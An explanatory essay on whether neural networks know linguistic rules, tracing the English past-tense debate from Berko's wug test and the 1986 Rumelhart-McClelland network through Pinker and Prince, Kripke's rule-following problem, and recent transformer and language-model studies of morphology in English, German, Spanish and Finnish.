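# Can a trained neural network know a rule? The English past tense and the description of what networks know

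## The English past tense and the network that learned it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs are close to the right ones. In the mid-1980s, two American psychologists trained one to turn English verbs into their past tenses. A network of this kind produces "walked" for "walk", which proves little because "walk" may have been among its examples. But it may also produce "ricked" for "rick", a verb that a psychologist invented for an experiment. Most people would say that a child who did this knows the rule of adding *-ed* to a verb to form the past tense. Does the network know that rule too? It behaves as if it does, but it contains only numbers and no statements about verbs.

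The past tense is a minor part of English grammar, but it became the test case for this question because it mixes regularity with exceptions. As Seidenberg and Plaut explain in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (2014), most verbs follow one pattern, which speakers readily extend to verbs they have never heard, while a minority depart from it to differing degrees, from "keep" and "kept" to "go" and "went".

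### Regular verbs, irregular verbs and the wug

Regular verbs add *-ed* to form the past tense. Even this simple rule has conditions, because the ending is pronounced in three ways, depending on the last sound of the stem. After *t* or *d*, it is an extra syllable ("melted"). After any other voiceless consonant, one made without vibrating the vocal cords, it is a *t* ("stopped"). After a vowel or any other voiced consonant, it is a *d* ("played", "climbed").

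Irregular verbs form the past in other ways. A few, like "go", have a past unrelated to the stem, but most belong to families: "sing" and "sang" go with "ring" and "rang", "sleep" and "slept" with "creep" and "crept", and verbs like "hit" and "cut" do not change. A verb that rhymes with an irregular one may still be regular. For example, "swim" becomes "swam", but "trim" becomes "trimmed". Irregular verbs also tend to be very common, so a child hears them early and often.

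Jean Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) tested whether children know more than the words they have heard. Berko showed preschool and first-grade children, aged four to seven, picture cards with invented words. One card showed a birdlike creature called a wug, then two of them, and the child had to complete a sentence with the plural. For the past tense, a card showed a man swinging an object. The child heard that the man knew how to "rick", that he was "ricking" and that he had done the same thing yesterday, and then had to say what he did yesterday. No child could have memorised "ricked", because the word did not exist. Berko also tested two real verbs, "melt" and "ring", for comparison.

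| Past tense | Regular ending required | Children correct |
|---|---|---|
| binged | *d* | 78% |
| glinged | *d* | 77% |
| ricked | *t* | 73% |
| melted (real verb) | extra syllable | 73% |
| spowed | *d* | 52% |
| motted | extra syllable | 33% |
| bodded | extra syllable | 31% |
| rang (real verb) | none, irregular | 17% |

The children could form "melted" but could not add the same ending to "mot" and "bod". Most of those who failed repeated the stem, as if it were already a past tense. Berko inferred that their rule was to add a *d*, which automatically becomes a *t* after a voiceless consonant, and that, unlike the adult rule, it did not yet include the extra syllable heard in "melted". Three quarters of her twelve adults, but almost none of the children, changed "gling" to "glang" or "glung", on the pattern of "sing" and "cling".

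Berko concluded that children of this age "operate with clearly delimited morphological rules", morphology being the part of grammar that deals with the forms of words. *What Toddlers Know They Don’t Know About Plurals*, in The American Scholar, quotes an interview decades later in which she still said that the study had shown clearly that young children "do have rules". Her experiment does rule out the idea that children only memorize finished words. But it shows that they have rules only if nothing except a rule could explain what such memory can't.

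Observations of children's everyday speech seemed to support that step. Psychologists described three stages. At first a child correctly uses a few common past tenses, mostly irregular ones such as "came", "got" and "went". Later the child knows many more verbs, most of them regular, and can form the past tense of invented ones, but starts to get previously correct words wrong, saying "comed" or even "camed". Eventually the child uses the correct irregular forms again, alongside the regular pattern. Researchers call this U-shaped learning because accuracy on the irregular verbs falls and then recovers. The stages blend into one another, and a single conversation may contain the correct form and both kinds of error.

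According to Thomas and McClelland's *Connectionist models of cognition*, the usual explanation in the early 1980s was that children have two mechanisms, one that learns the rule and one that memorises the exceptions. On this account, a child says "comed" when memory fails to block the rule.

### Units, weights and learning from error

A neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number that measures how strongly it is on while the network processes a given input. In the past-tense model, a unit is either on (1) or off (0). Each connection has a positive or negative weight, which determines how strongly activity in one unit pushes the next towards on or off. A unit's threshold is the total push above which it is more likely to be on than off.

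Activations change with every input, while weights change only during training and store what the network retains from it. In learning by error correction, the program compares the network's output for an example with the correct output. Wherever a unit is wrong, the program slightly shifts the weights leading into that unit to make the same error less likely next time.

### The 1986 model

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that performs a version of Berko's task. It takes in the sound of a verb stem and produces the sound of a past-tense form. It does not handle meaning or sentences, and during training it receives stems already paired with their correct past forms, so the model leaves out much of what a child must work out.

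Rumelhart and McClelland first had to find a way to present words to a fixed set of units. They started from Wayne Wickelgren's idea of breaking a word into overlapping triples, each made up of a sound and the sounds just before and after it. "Cat" yields three triples, with the word's edges counting as neighbours. Triples keep the order of the sounds without numbering their positions, and they capture the context that English endings depend on. But 35 distinct sounds give 42,875 possible triples, even before counting word edges, and one unit for each would mean about two billion connections. With a separate unit for each triple, the network also could not apply what it learned about one triple to similar ones.

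So they broke the sounds down into features, such as vowel or consonant, front or back of the mouth, voiced or voiceless. Each input unit stands for a triple of features. One unit, for instance, is on for any word with a vowel between two consonants that stop the airflow through the mouth, such as "came" or "map". Cutting redundant combinations left 460 units. Each sound triple turns on 16 of them, and a further step called blurring also turns on most of the units for closely similar feature triples. Each verb is therefore represented by many units, which also help represent many other verbs.

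Rumelhart and McClelland chose this coding so that verbs that sound alike would have overlapping patterns, and they said they wanted a natural basis for generalisation. The trained network's abilities come partly from its examples and partly from this choice, which was made before any learning started.

A second set of 460 units represents the past tense in the same code. A connection runs from every input unit to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, all of them zero at the outset. There are no units in between. To process a stem, the program adds up, for each output unit, the weights on the connections from all the input units that are on. This sum is the unit's net input. The unit then comes on with a probability given by the logistic function:

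p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(net − θ) / T))

Here θ is the unit's threshold and T, the "temperature", sets how random the unit's response is. If the net input equals the threshold, the unit turns on half the time. Rumelhart and McClelland set T at 200, so a net input 200 above the threshold gives a probability of about 73 percent, and one 600 above it gives about 95 percent. The same stem can therefore produce different outputs on different occasions. The randomness also slows learning, so the regular verbs interfere with the irregular ones for longer.

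Under the learning rule, the program adjusts an output unit only when the unit is wrong. If the unit is off and should be on, the program raises the weight from every active input unit by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, the program does the reverse.

"Give" and "live" were both among the first verbs in training. If the output for "give" includes a feature triple that belongs to the end of "gived", the program weakens the connections that led to it. Some of those connections start from input units that "live" also activates, and "lived" needs that feature, so the next presentation of "live" may strengthen them again. Over many rounds the weights settle into values that serve both verbs, with no connection reserved for "give" or for *-ed*.

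The network outputs a pattern of 460 ones and zeros, often with some errors. A separate decoding network, which does no learning, turns this pattern back into speech sounds. Candidate sounds compete to account for the active features, and each candidate gains strength in proportion to the features that it alone can account for. For most of the study, Rumelhart and McClelland supplied the candidates themselves: the correct past, the bare stem, and two childlike errors (for "give", "gived" and "gaved"). For the final test, the decoder had to assemble a form freely from all the sound triples in their list of verbs. This took about 28 hours of computing for 86 verbs. They estimated that using this method throughout the training would have taken more than three years.

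### Training and scores

The 506 verbs came from a standard count of word frequency in English. Training began with ten passes through the ten most frequent verbs, eight of them irregular. Then 410 verbs of medium frequency were added, 334 regular and 76 irregular, and the program ran through all 420 another 190 times. The remaining 86 verbs were not used in training.

After the first ten rounds, the network did about equally well on its regular and irregular verbs. When the 410 new verbs were added, performance on the frequent irregular ones dropped, and from about round 11 to round 30 the regularised forms of these verbs were together stronger than the correct forms. After that the correct forms were stronger again, and by round 200 the network made almost no errors on all 420 verbs.

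The network's curve is U-shaped like the children's, but the timing of the dip depends largely on the training schedule, since the dip begins exactly when many new verbs, most of them regular, are added. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated how sudden this change is, but defended it by arguing that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

The network's finer resemblances to children depend less on the training schedule. Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had found that preschool children tend to leave verbs ending in *t* or *d* unchanged in the past tense, and the network developed the same tendency. The children regularised verbs like "blow" and "blew" the most and verbs like "catch" and "caught" some of the least. Early in the second phase of training, the network's ranking of the verb classes was close to theirs. Errors like "camed" also became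 more common relative to errors like "comed" as training went on, a shift Stanley Kuczaj had reported in children.

The counterpart of "rick" was a set of 86 verbs that the network had never processed. With its weights now frozen, the network produced over 90 percent of their sound features correctly. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in the technical report that preceded the chapter, gave figures of 92 percent for the regular verbs and almost 85 percent for the irregular ones.

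Whole words are a harder test than features. For 48 of the 72 unseen regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only response above the cut-off. For another 12, it appeared alongside a rival, which was stronger in five cases. The network's strongest response was therefore correct for 55 of the 72 verbs. For six verbs, including "jump", no response rose above the cut-off. The network's strongest response never had the wrong sound of *-ed*, a better result than that of Berko's children, who could not extend the ending of "melted" to new verbs.

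Some of the network's errors look human, such as "slept" for "slip" and "catched" for "catch". For "cling" and "weep" it produced the correct "clung" and "wept", but in each case it also produced a regularised form at least as strongly. Other errors do not look human, such as "toureder" for "tour" and "membled" for "mail". For seven verbs it doubled the ending, as in "typted". Rumelhart and McClelland thought people unlikely to say "membled" or "toureder", though they expected that speakers do sometimes double the ending. These failures soon drew criticism, most influentially from Steven Pinker and Alan Prince.

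Rumelhart and McClelland anticipated criticism of their network's errors by arguing that children don't apply rules perfectly either. By their calculation, Berko's subjects gave the regular form for only 51 percent of her invented verbs. This comparison helps defend the network's error rate, but it does less to defend the kind of errors it made, because Berko's children mostly erred by leaving the verb unchanged.

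### What Rumelhart and McClelland claimed

Rumelhart and McClelland opposed a particular account of what speakers know. Everyone agreed that speakers know the rules of their language in some sense, even though they can't recite them. On the account they opposed, the mind contains the rules as written-out propositions and uses them to produce and understand speech, but speakers can't recite them because they are held in a closed-off subsystem or in a code that the rest of the mind can't use. Rumelhart and McClelland called these "explicit inaccessible rules". On this account, people learn a language by framing such rules as hypotheses and rejecting those that fail.

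They proposed that a mechanism can behave lawfully without containing any statement of the law. They illustrated this with the honeycomb, an example they took from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A short rule describes its regular cells, but the regularity comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, a process that doesn't use the rule. Similarly, they argued, the past-tense network applies one uniform procedure to every verb, regular or irregular, old or new, and its weights produce the pattern "add *-ed*" although the pattern isn't written anywhere in them. A child who learned this way would never have to discover what the rule is, or even that there is one.

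Rumelhart and McClelland's model shows that a system with no stored rule can add the regular ending to verbs it has never processed, so producing "ricked" does not by itself show that a speaker has a rule in the head. The model's ability to do this cannot show that children work the same way. To support that claim, Rumelhart and McClelland relied on the model's detailed match with children's errors.

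They also did not want to abolish rules. They wrote that there is "no denying" that rules characterise people's performance fairly closely, and they expected rules to be even more useful for describing whole sentences. But they thought the fit was sometimes only approximate, for people as well as for networks. In earlier work on reading, they had found that a string such as SLNT, which breaks the spelling patterns of English, helps readers perceive its letters as much as SLET does. Their model of word perception, which contained no spelling rules, showed the same effect.

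Rumelhart and McClelland left partly open what to call the thing their past-tense network had acquired. One could regard the whole network as a single large rule that turns stems into past tenses, or as a store of memorised pairs that supplies new forms by analogy. They thought neither description was quite right. The network stores associations, but it stores them all in the same weights, where similar verbs reinforce one another. If the codes of the verbs had nothing in common, it could not generalise at all.

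## How networks inflect verbs they have not seen

In the weakest sense, a system knows a rule if it conforms to it, meaning that its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. A system can conform more or less closely, and over a limited range of inputs. Rumelhart and McClelland's network, for example, conformed to the rule of adding *-ed* for most, but not all, of the regular verbs it had not seen in training.

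This is too weak to count as knowledge. A falling stone drops about 4.9 metres in the first second and four times as far in two, as the law of falling bodies requires, but nobody thinks the stone knows the law. A child who says "bringed" makes a mistake, which adults correct, but a stone cannot make a mistake, because if stones fell differently, physicists would have to correct the law.

A test on new verbs directly measures only whether a network's outputs conform to a rule. Concluding more, for example that the network has one particular rule and not another, requires a further argument, and there is a well-known reason to doubt that outputs alone can provide one.

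### Plus, quus and *-ed*

Saul Kripke gave the reason in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added a number larger than 56 and who now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that the word "plus", as this person has always used it, meant not addition but another function, which Kripke called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

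x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, the answer should have been 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. A longer history of sums wouldn't help, because the sceptic could replace 57 with a larger number.

Kripke considered several replies to the sceptic. The person might say that adding means counting two heaps of things together. But they have only ever counted finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. They might instead say that they already had a disposition, or standing tendency, to answer 125 before the question came up. Kripke objected that this tendency is finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. He added that people also tend to make mistakes, so how someone would answer does not determine how they ought to answer. He thought appealing to machines was no better, because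 machines break down, and whether a particular output is a malfunction depends on which program the designer meant the machine to run.

Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule a person follows. Someone who tests a network has a more modest problem, which is to find out from a limited number of outputs which rule the network's behaviour fits. But the same trick works here. Take the rule "add *-ed* to stems of up to thirty sounds and leave longer stems unchanged". It agrees with the ordinary rule on "walk", on "rick" and on any other regular verb that an experimenter is likely to try. A tester who made up a verb of 31 sounds could eliminate this rule, but not a similar one with a limit of forty. (W. V. Quine raised a harder problem, that two sets of rules may agree on every possible input, so that no output could decide between them.)

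It is more reasonable to suspect a network than a child of following a rule that applies only to words up to a certain length. In the 2026 version of *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney cite a network that Verna Dankers and colleagues trained on German plurals. The network relied partly on features that a linguist would include in a rule, such as a noun's gender and its last letters, but it also used the noun's length to predict the rare ending *-s*.

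### What a new verb can still test

No set of tests can eliminate every alternative explanation to a rule, but a test can eliminate a particular one if it and the rule predict different outputs. Berko's test with invented verbs eliminated the idea that children only memorise inflected words. Two other explanations matter for networks. One is that the network extends whichever pattern was most common in training. This is hard to test in English because the regular pattern is also by far the most common.

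The other rival is analogy, in which a system inflects a new word by its resemblance to stored ones. Psychologists have given this idea a precise form. Let s(w, v) be the similarity between a new word w and a stored word v, a number that shrinks as the sounds of the two words diverge. The support for an ending e is the sum of s(w, v) over all stored words v that take e, and the probability of the ending is its share of the total:

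P(e | w) = support for e / support for all endings together

A simple rule of adding *-ed* predicts the same ending for every new verb, even one that sounds unlike any English verb. Analogy predicts that a verb's past tense depends on its neighbours, the verbs that sound like it, so "gling" should often become "glang" or "glung" because of "sing" and "cling". If the system stores each occurrence of a word separately, common neighbours should also have more influence than rare ones. The two accounts predict the same form when all of a verb's neighbours are regular, so most regular verbs don't help to tell them apart.

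Rules can also imitate some behaviour that people associate with networks. In *On Language and Connectionism*, their 1988 critique of the Rumelhart and McClelland model, Pinker and Prince sketched a learner that builds rules by comparing stems with their past tenses. From "speak" and "spoke" it learns a narrow rule, which changes the vowel to *o* between *p* and *k*. From "tip" and "tipped" it learns to add *t* after *p*, and from "walk" and "walked" to add *t* after *k*. Since these last two rules make the same change, the learner merges them into one that covers every consonant of the same type as *p* and *k*, with a strength of 2 because two verbs support it. When a new verb arrives, all the matching rules compete, and the winner depends on how strong each rule is and how closely it matches the verb.

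Pinker and Prince offered this sketch to show that a system of rules, like a network, can be sensitive to frequency and can have regular and irregular forms compete. They did not mean it as a serious theory of children. If they are right, the gradual learning and childlike errors of the 1986 network are no evidence against rules in children. The sketch also makes the difference between rule and analogy smaller, because a learner with hundreds of narrow rules, each for verbs of a certain sound, will often predict much the same forms as one that compares new verbs with stored ones.

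### The errors of the 1986 network

Pinker and Prince also examined the network's responses to the 72 unseen regular verbs. For 18 of them, the network gave a wrong form, either alone or alongside the correct one. Four of these verbs had what they called grossly bizarre outputs: "squakt" for "squat", "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "maded" for "mate". They judged the outputs for three more to be far from correct, such as "brawned" for "brown". Seven showed a strong tendency to double the ending, as in "steppeded" and "mappeded". Adding the six verbs that got no response to these 14 gives 20 seriously wrong results out of 72, or 28 percent.

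This count is somewhat harsh. Only six verbs in the whole set had nothing but wrong responses, so in at least half of the cases with bizarre, distant or doubled forms, the network also produced the correct past tense. Going by the strongest response alone, the network failed on 17 verbs, or 24 percent, which is still far from an adult's performance.

The kind of error matters more than the number. Pinker and Prince pointed to vowel changes such as "slept" for "slip", "sept" for "sip" and "shipt" for "shape". The network was extending patterns that only a few verbs follow before it had mastered one with more than three hundred examples. We would expect this of a system that relies on resemblance to particular words, though a learner with badly chosen narrow rules might do the same.

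One defence is that children are not perfect at Berko's task either. Pinker and Prince answered that such tasks are notorious for underestimating what children know, and that children grow up anyway. No adult in an ordinary conversation is at a loss for the past tense of "soak" or "glare", and adults can recognise their own slips. They compared a theory that accounts only for errors to a model of an engine that does nothing, and so imitates only the engine's failure to start on cold mornings.

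The errors show that this network did not conform to the adult rule at the end of its training. They don't show whether networks in general must fail in this way. Pinker and Prince thought that many of the failures came from the design the model shared with other networks, in particular because it had no way to represent a verb stem independently of its sounds. But the 1986 network was also small, coded sounds in a peculiar way, and had only one layer of weights, and any of these could have caused the failures.

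### Better networks and human judgements

Thirty years later, researchers could separate these explanations. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used an encoder-decoder, a design that engineers had developed for machine translation. The encoder reads the stem one sound at a time, and the decoder produces the past tense one sound at a time, using the encoder's output. The network doesn't need words coded into triples or a list of candidate answers, and it starts with no information about which sounds are alike.

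Kirov and Cotterell took 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and trained the network on 80 percent of them, with each verb appearing equally often. They divided the rest into a development set and a test set. The network formed the correct past tense of 98.9 percent of the regular verbs in the test set. Its few errors on unseen regular verbs were wrong vowels, such as "thun" for "thin" and "drooled" for "drawl". When it failed on an unseen irregular verb, it always produced a regular form such as "throwed", as a person who had never heard "threw" would.

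Pinker and Prince had expected the 1986 network's successors to fail in the same ways, and this result shows they were wrong about regular verbs. It does not show how the new network produced its answers. The network got 28.6 percent of the irregular verbs in the test set right. Resemblance easily explains some of these successes, since the network had seen "tell" before it was tested on "retell", and "fling" and "cling" before "sling". But Pinker and Prince's merging learner could also have found a rule for *-ing* verbs.

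For comparison, Kirov and Cotterell ran a rule learner of that sort, written by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes. It inflected every unseen regular verb correctly but got every irregular verb wrong, including those in its training set. Because irregular verbs are rare in the test set, the two systems had similar overall scores, 95.1 percent for the network and 94.5 percent for the rule learner. We therefore cannot tell from a high score on unseen verbs what kind of system produced it.

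They deliberately left aside whether their network uses rules. In their view, any system that picks up systematic, predictable patterns may be called rule-governed. Being rule-governed in this sense means only conforming to rules, so their definition settles the question Pinker and Prince had argued about.

Their other test used invented verbs for which Albright and Hayes had collected past tenses from 24 people. The regular past tense of "rife", for instance, is "rifed", and a plausible irregular one is "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell compared how often people gave each form with the probability that the network assigned to it. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, while the rule learner scored 0.35 and 0.36.

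This comparison tests whether the network departs from the rule of adding *-ed* for the same verbs as people do. Someone who answers "rofe" violates the rule, so a system that always followed it would match people badly.

Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater replied in *Are We There Yet?* (2019) that this match was unreliable. They trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random weights and found that its correlation with the human answers varied between runs. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues give the range as 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. When Corkery and her colleagues treated each trained network as one participant and pooled the answers, the networks fitted the human data less well than Albright and Hayes's rule learner did. They did not dispute the network's accuracy on real verbs, but their result undermines the argument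 that this accuracy shows the network generalises as people do. They left open whether some other network might.

German gives a cleaner test of whether networks merely extend the most common pattern, because no German plural ending covers a majority of nouns. Kate McCurdy and colleagues tested encoder-decoders on invented German nouns in 2020. According to the summary in Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues, the networks gave about 80 percent of the nouns the ending *-e*, while people chose it for 45 percent. The networks applied a frequent ending almost as if it were a general rule. If similar networks do this in English, they will appear to have learned the regular rule when they may only be extending the most common pattern.

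### Does the mix of verbs matter?

Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, tried to separate these possibilities by changing what the network learns from. They used small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, and distinguished three kinds of learner. An ideal symbolic learner sorts verbs into regular and irregular and applies an exact rule to the regular ones. A pattern associator, like the 1986 network, has no such categories. They expected to find the third kind, which has the categories but applies them unreliably.

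They tested their models on 60 regular and 20 irregular verbs that were not in the training data. In some versions they drew a limited selection of regular verbs for each round of training, so that irregular verbs made up a larger share. The table gives the results for their basic model.

| Verbs in the training data or in each round | Unseen regular verbs correct | Unseen irregular verbs correct |
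|---|---|---|
| all 3,959 (4% irregular) | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 283 regular, 129 irregular | 77.0% | 21.0% |
| 129 regular, 129 irregular | 72.7% | 23.0% |
| 48 regular, 129 irregular | 58.7% | 32.0% |

An ideal rule-follower would not behave like this, because hearing more irregular verbs should not make it forget the rule of adding *-ed*. Part of the decline may have occurred because the smaller selections also gave the model fewer examples overall. But a shortage of examples would not explain why the model got more of the irregular verbs right as the share of regular verbs fell.

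When irregular verbs appeared in training as often as they do in real English, instead of once each, accuracy on unseen irregular verbs rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, while accuracy on regular verbs barely changed. Accuracy on regular verbs depended instead on variety, which Ma and Gao took as a sign of symbolic learning. They also pointed out that about 90 percent of the errors on irregular verbs came from putting the verb in the wrong category, such as giving "seeked" as the past tense of "seek", and that models that had to label each verb as regular or irregular before inflecting it usually chose the right label.

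These results rule out the ideal symbolic learner, but they do not show that the networks are unreliable symbolic learners. Pinker and Prince had already observed that the 1986 network, a classic pattern associator, generalises a change more readily when more different verbs exemplify it. An analogical system would do the same, because each additional regular verb adds to the support for *-ed*. Ma and Gao supplied the two category labels themselves, as part of the output the models had to learn.

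On the invented verbs from Albright and Hayes, the fit with people was again poor and erratic. The correlation for regular forms ranged from −0.19 to 0.70 across versions of the model. People gave an irregular form at least occasionally for all 58 verbs except "nace". The two versions closest to the human data gave only regular forms for 27 and 36 of the verbs. For other verbs they produced irregular forms most of the time, so they tended to give one kind of answer for each verb, while people varied.

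### *-ity* or *-ness*

English regular verbs are so regular that rule and analogy mostly predict the same thing, which is a weakness of all these studies. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, avoids this problem by examining how a language model turns adjectives into nouns instead of how it forms the past tense. A language model is a network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next.

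Some adjectives form nouns predictably. Those ending in *-able* take *-ity* ("available", "availability"), and those ending in *-ish* take *-ness* ("selfish", "selfishness"). Adjectives ending in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. English has "sensitivity" but "effectiveness", and "curiosity" but "seriousness". A learner that relies on general rules and one that compares each word with similar words it knows should make different choices for invented adjectives ending in *-ive* or *-ous*.

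Hofmann and colleagues chose GPT-J because its training text is public. This let them fit a rule learner and an analogical learner to the words GPT-J had learned from, and check which better predicted its choices for invented adjectives. For the predictable types, the two did equally well. For the variable types, the analogical learner predicted GPT-J's choices much better. Even for the predictable types, GPT-J's choices also depended on how frequent individual words were in its training text, whereas a rule that assigns *-ity* to adjectives in *-able* would ignore word frequency.

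This is the best evidence so far that a language model can treat new words by analogy even where its behavior looks perfectly regular. It counts against the rule learner tested in the study and against any rule that treats all adjectives of a type alike. A more elaborate set of rules, whose strengths depend on how frequent particular words are, might still fit the results, but it would differ little from an analogical system.

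An analogical formula that predicts GPT-J's behaviour also does not show that GPT-J looks words up in a stored list. Rumelhart and McClelland's network, for example, responds to resemblance but keeps no separate record of any verb. The result also may not hold for the past tense, where one pattern dominates far more than either *-ity* or *-ness* does.

### An irregular pattern in Spanish

Spanish verbs offer a different kind of test because some follow a systematic irregular pattern with no evident basis in sound or meaning. The verb *poner* ("to put") has the stem *pon-* in most of the present tense, as in *pones* ("you put"). But "I put" is *pongo*, and the same stem *pong-* appears throughout the present subjunctive, which Spanish uses after expressions such as "it is necessary that". Linguists call the pattern L-shaped, after the shape these forms make in a table of the verb. Roughly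 7 percent of Spanish verbs follow it.

In 2015 Andrew Nevins and colleagues tested whether speakers extend the pattern to invented verbs. They gave 107 people a sentence containing two forms with different stems, such as *tú llutes* ("you llut") and *yo lluso* ("I llut"), and asked for a third. A speaker who had learned the pattern as a general rule should have used the stem of *lluso* in the subjunctive nearly every time. Speakers used the stem the pattern requires in only 33 percent of their answers.

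Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues gave the same invented verbs to small transformers trained only on Spanish verbs. L-shaped verbs made up 10, 50 or 90 percent of the training verbs, with 10 percent being close to real Spanish. The models used the expected stem in 43 to 49 percent of cases, more often than speakers did. Speakers generally preferred the regular alternative, while the models were nearly neutral when trained on the more natural mixtures and favoured the irregular stem when most of the training verbs had it.

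They then tested whether resemblance to real verbs mattered. The model trained on the realistic mixture was more likely to give an irregular answer if the invented stem sounded like the stem of a real L-shaped verb. The model trained on equal numbers showed the same effect more weakly. They found no such effect among speakers. The two models' results are hard to reconcile with a rule that ignores how a stem sounds, and they fit analogy well.

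The human result is less certain. The analysis included only about 750 human answers, against about 8,000 for each group of models, so it could have missed a modest effect of resemblance. The speakers also read whole sentences, while the models received only the verb forms and labels for person, number and mood. Even if resemblance does not affect speakers' answers in this task, they might be applying a rule of keeping stems regular, or they might find the invented verbs too strange to compare with anything.

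*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), by the same three researchers, compares five transformers that differ in how they process those grammatical labels. Two give each label its own position in the sequence, like any other symbol. The other three ignore the position of labels. With 10 percent of L-shaped verbs in training, these three were correct for 68 to 70 percent of the forms of real verbs that they had not seen, compared with 53 and 59 percent for the first two. The three models' stem accuracy across the forms of real verbs also showed the L-shaped grouping, with "I put" grouped with the subjunctive.

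The results were different for the invented verbs. The table shows how often speakers and models used the stem that the L-shaped pattern requires. The models are again those trained on the realistic mixture.

| | "I" form, indicative | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Models in which labels have a position | 47–50% | 47–50% |
| Models that disregard the position of labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |

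On the invented verbs, the models that had done best on real verbs followed a simpler pattern, with one stem for the subjunctive and another for everything else. This is a practical form of Kripke's problem, because a tester who had used only real verbs would have credited these models with the L-shaped pattern. The results on invented verbs rule out that description but don't establish what should replace it. The invented verbs alternate between sounds, such as *s* and *t*, that do not alternate in real Spanish verbs, so the models may have learned the L-shaped pattern only for the alternations that appeared in their training data.

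This comparison of five transformers also suggests that networks favour the common pattern, whether or not it is regular. The models did badly on whichever type of verb was rare in training. When 90 percent of the training verbs were L-shaped, all five got only 24 to 29 percent of the forms of unseen regular verbs right, even though regular verbs keep one stem throughout and ought to be the easiest to learn.

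### Large language models

Unlike the models in the Spanish studies, which were trained only on verb forms, large language models learn from a vast amount of ordinary text. They now do about as well as people on simple tests with invented words. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Berko's test to six of these models and to 160 speakers of English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The test covered plurals rather than past tenses, with 30 invented nouns in each language. In the English prompt, a "sottle" appeared in a garden and was then joined by another.

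BERT, the oldest of the models, failed almost completely in every language. The other five (two versions of ChatGPT, Grok 3, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not differ significantly from people overall. In English they did better than people, who averaged 84.8 percent, and Mistral made no mistakes. But some of the human errors had little to do with grammar, such as mistyping words or answering "computer" when the invented noun was "fomputer".

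The five models were weakest in Catalan. Pantelidou and colleagues found that a language's number of speakers predicted accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did, and they inferred that the amount of training text matters most. This conclusion is tentative because they tested only four languages and used the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of text. Still, the result suggests that success on new words depends on more than how simple the rule is.

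These scores show that the models can do more than repeat plurals they have seen. They give little evidence of whether the models use a rule or analogy, because the experimenters made up the nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, which gave "mucumber", "rospital" and "bocket". Each closely resembles a real noun with a regular plural, so analogy with "cucumber" yields "mucumbers" just as surely as a rule does. All six models are also older than those now in use, but a higher score from a newer model on the same nouns would not settle the question either.

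Rare forms of real words can be more revealing, because they too are unlikely to have occurred in training. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2024), in *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words*, used a rule-based program to generate some 25 million forms of Finnish nouns and asked language models to analyse 2,000 of them. One part of the task was to identify the possessive ending. In this set, the last two letters of the word always determine the answer, so a few lines of code could get it right every time. GPT-4-turbo, then among the strongest models, came close to 100 percent but occasionally mistook the ending *-nne* ("your", to several people) for its singular counterpart. On the full analysis, which also included number and case, it scored below the 84 percent reached by a small network trained on 80,000 examples of the task.

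The errors with *-nne* show that use of the rule in this task was not perfect. But the task was to label forms, not to produce them, and Moisio and colleagues acknowledged that a model might fail to name an ending it uses correctly in a sentence.

The regular rule and analogy give different plurals for one English noun in the study by Pantelidou and colleagues, "sungus". The word comes from "fungus", whose plural is often "fungi". The rule gives "sunguses", and analogy with "fungus" gives "sungi". People and language models each produced both forms, and the experimenters marked "sungi" as an error.

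## Rules as operations on variables

Both "sunguses" and "sungi" are sensible plurals, and from neither can we work out what is inside the system that produced it. In the strongest sense of having a rule, what is inside is the whole question. A system has the past-tense rule in this sense only if it contains a general operation: take any verb stem and add *-ed*. "Verb stem" is here a variable, a placeholder that the operation treats alike whatever fills it. Gary Marcus, in *Relations between Variables* (2001), compares such rules to equations:

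past = stem + *ed*

To use the equation, a system substitutes a particular stem for the variable, copies it and attaches the ending. The procedure is the same whether or not the system has encountered that stem before, whereas a lookup table has no output for a stem that isn't in it. Marcus concentrates on operations like the one in the equation because every new input requires a new output, which memory can't supply.

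### Written rules and built-in rules

Rumelhart and McClelland argued against the view that the mind stores rules as propositions and consults them. But a system can perform a general operation without storing any statement of it. A simple pocket calculator adds any two numbers that fit on its display because of how its circuits are wired, and it need not contain instructions for addition. A computer running a program, by contrast, reads its instructions from memory.

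Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this distinction in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they defended what they called classical theories, which hold that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. They complained that connectionists, who model the mind with networks, always assumed that such theories require written rules. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a classical machine needs explicit symbols for the things it works on, but its rules can be built into it. For example, a program that analyses sentences has to produce an explicit description of each sentence's structure, but its grammar can be hard-wired.

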